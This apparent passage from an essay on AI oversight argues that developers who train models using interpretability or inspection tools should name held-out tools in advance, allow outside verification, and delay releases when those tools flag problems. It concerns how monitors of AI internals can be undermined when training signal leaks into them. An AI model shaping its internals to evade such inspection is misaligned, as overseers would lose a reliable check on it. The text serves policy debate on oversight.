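Laboratory experiments can't settle how companies will behave. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if developers named, before training, the inspection tools they would keep out of it, let outsiders check that no training signal came from those tools, and delayed a release when one of them flagged a possible problem. If companies instead widely trained on internals without publishing such checks, even people who expect the method to work would have a reason to oppose using it in frontier models.
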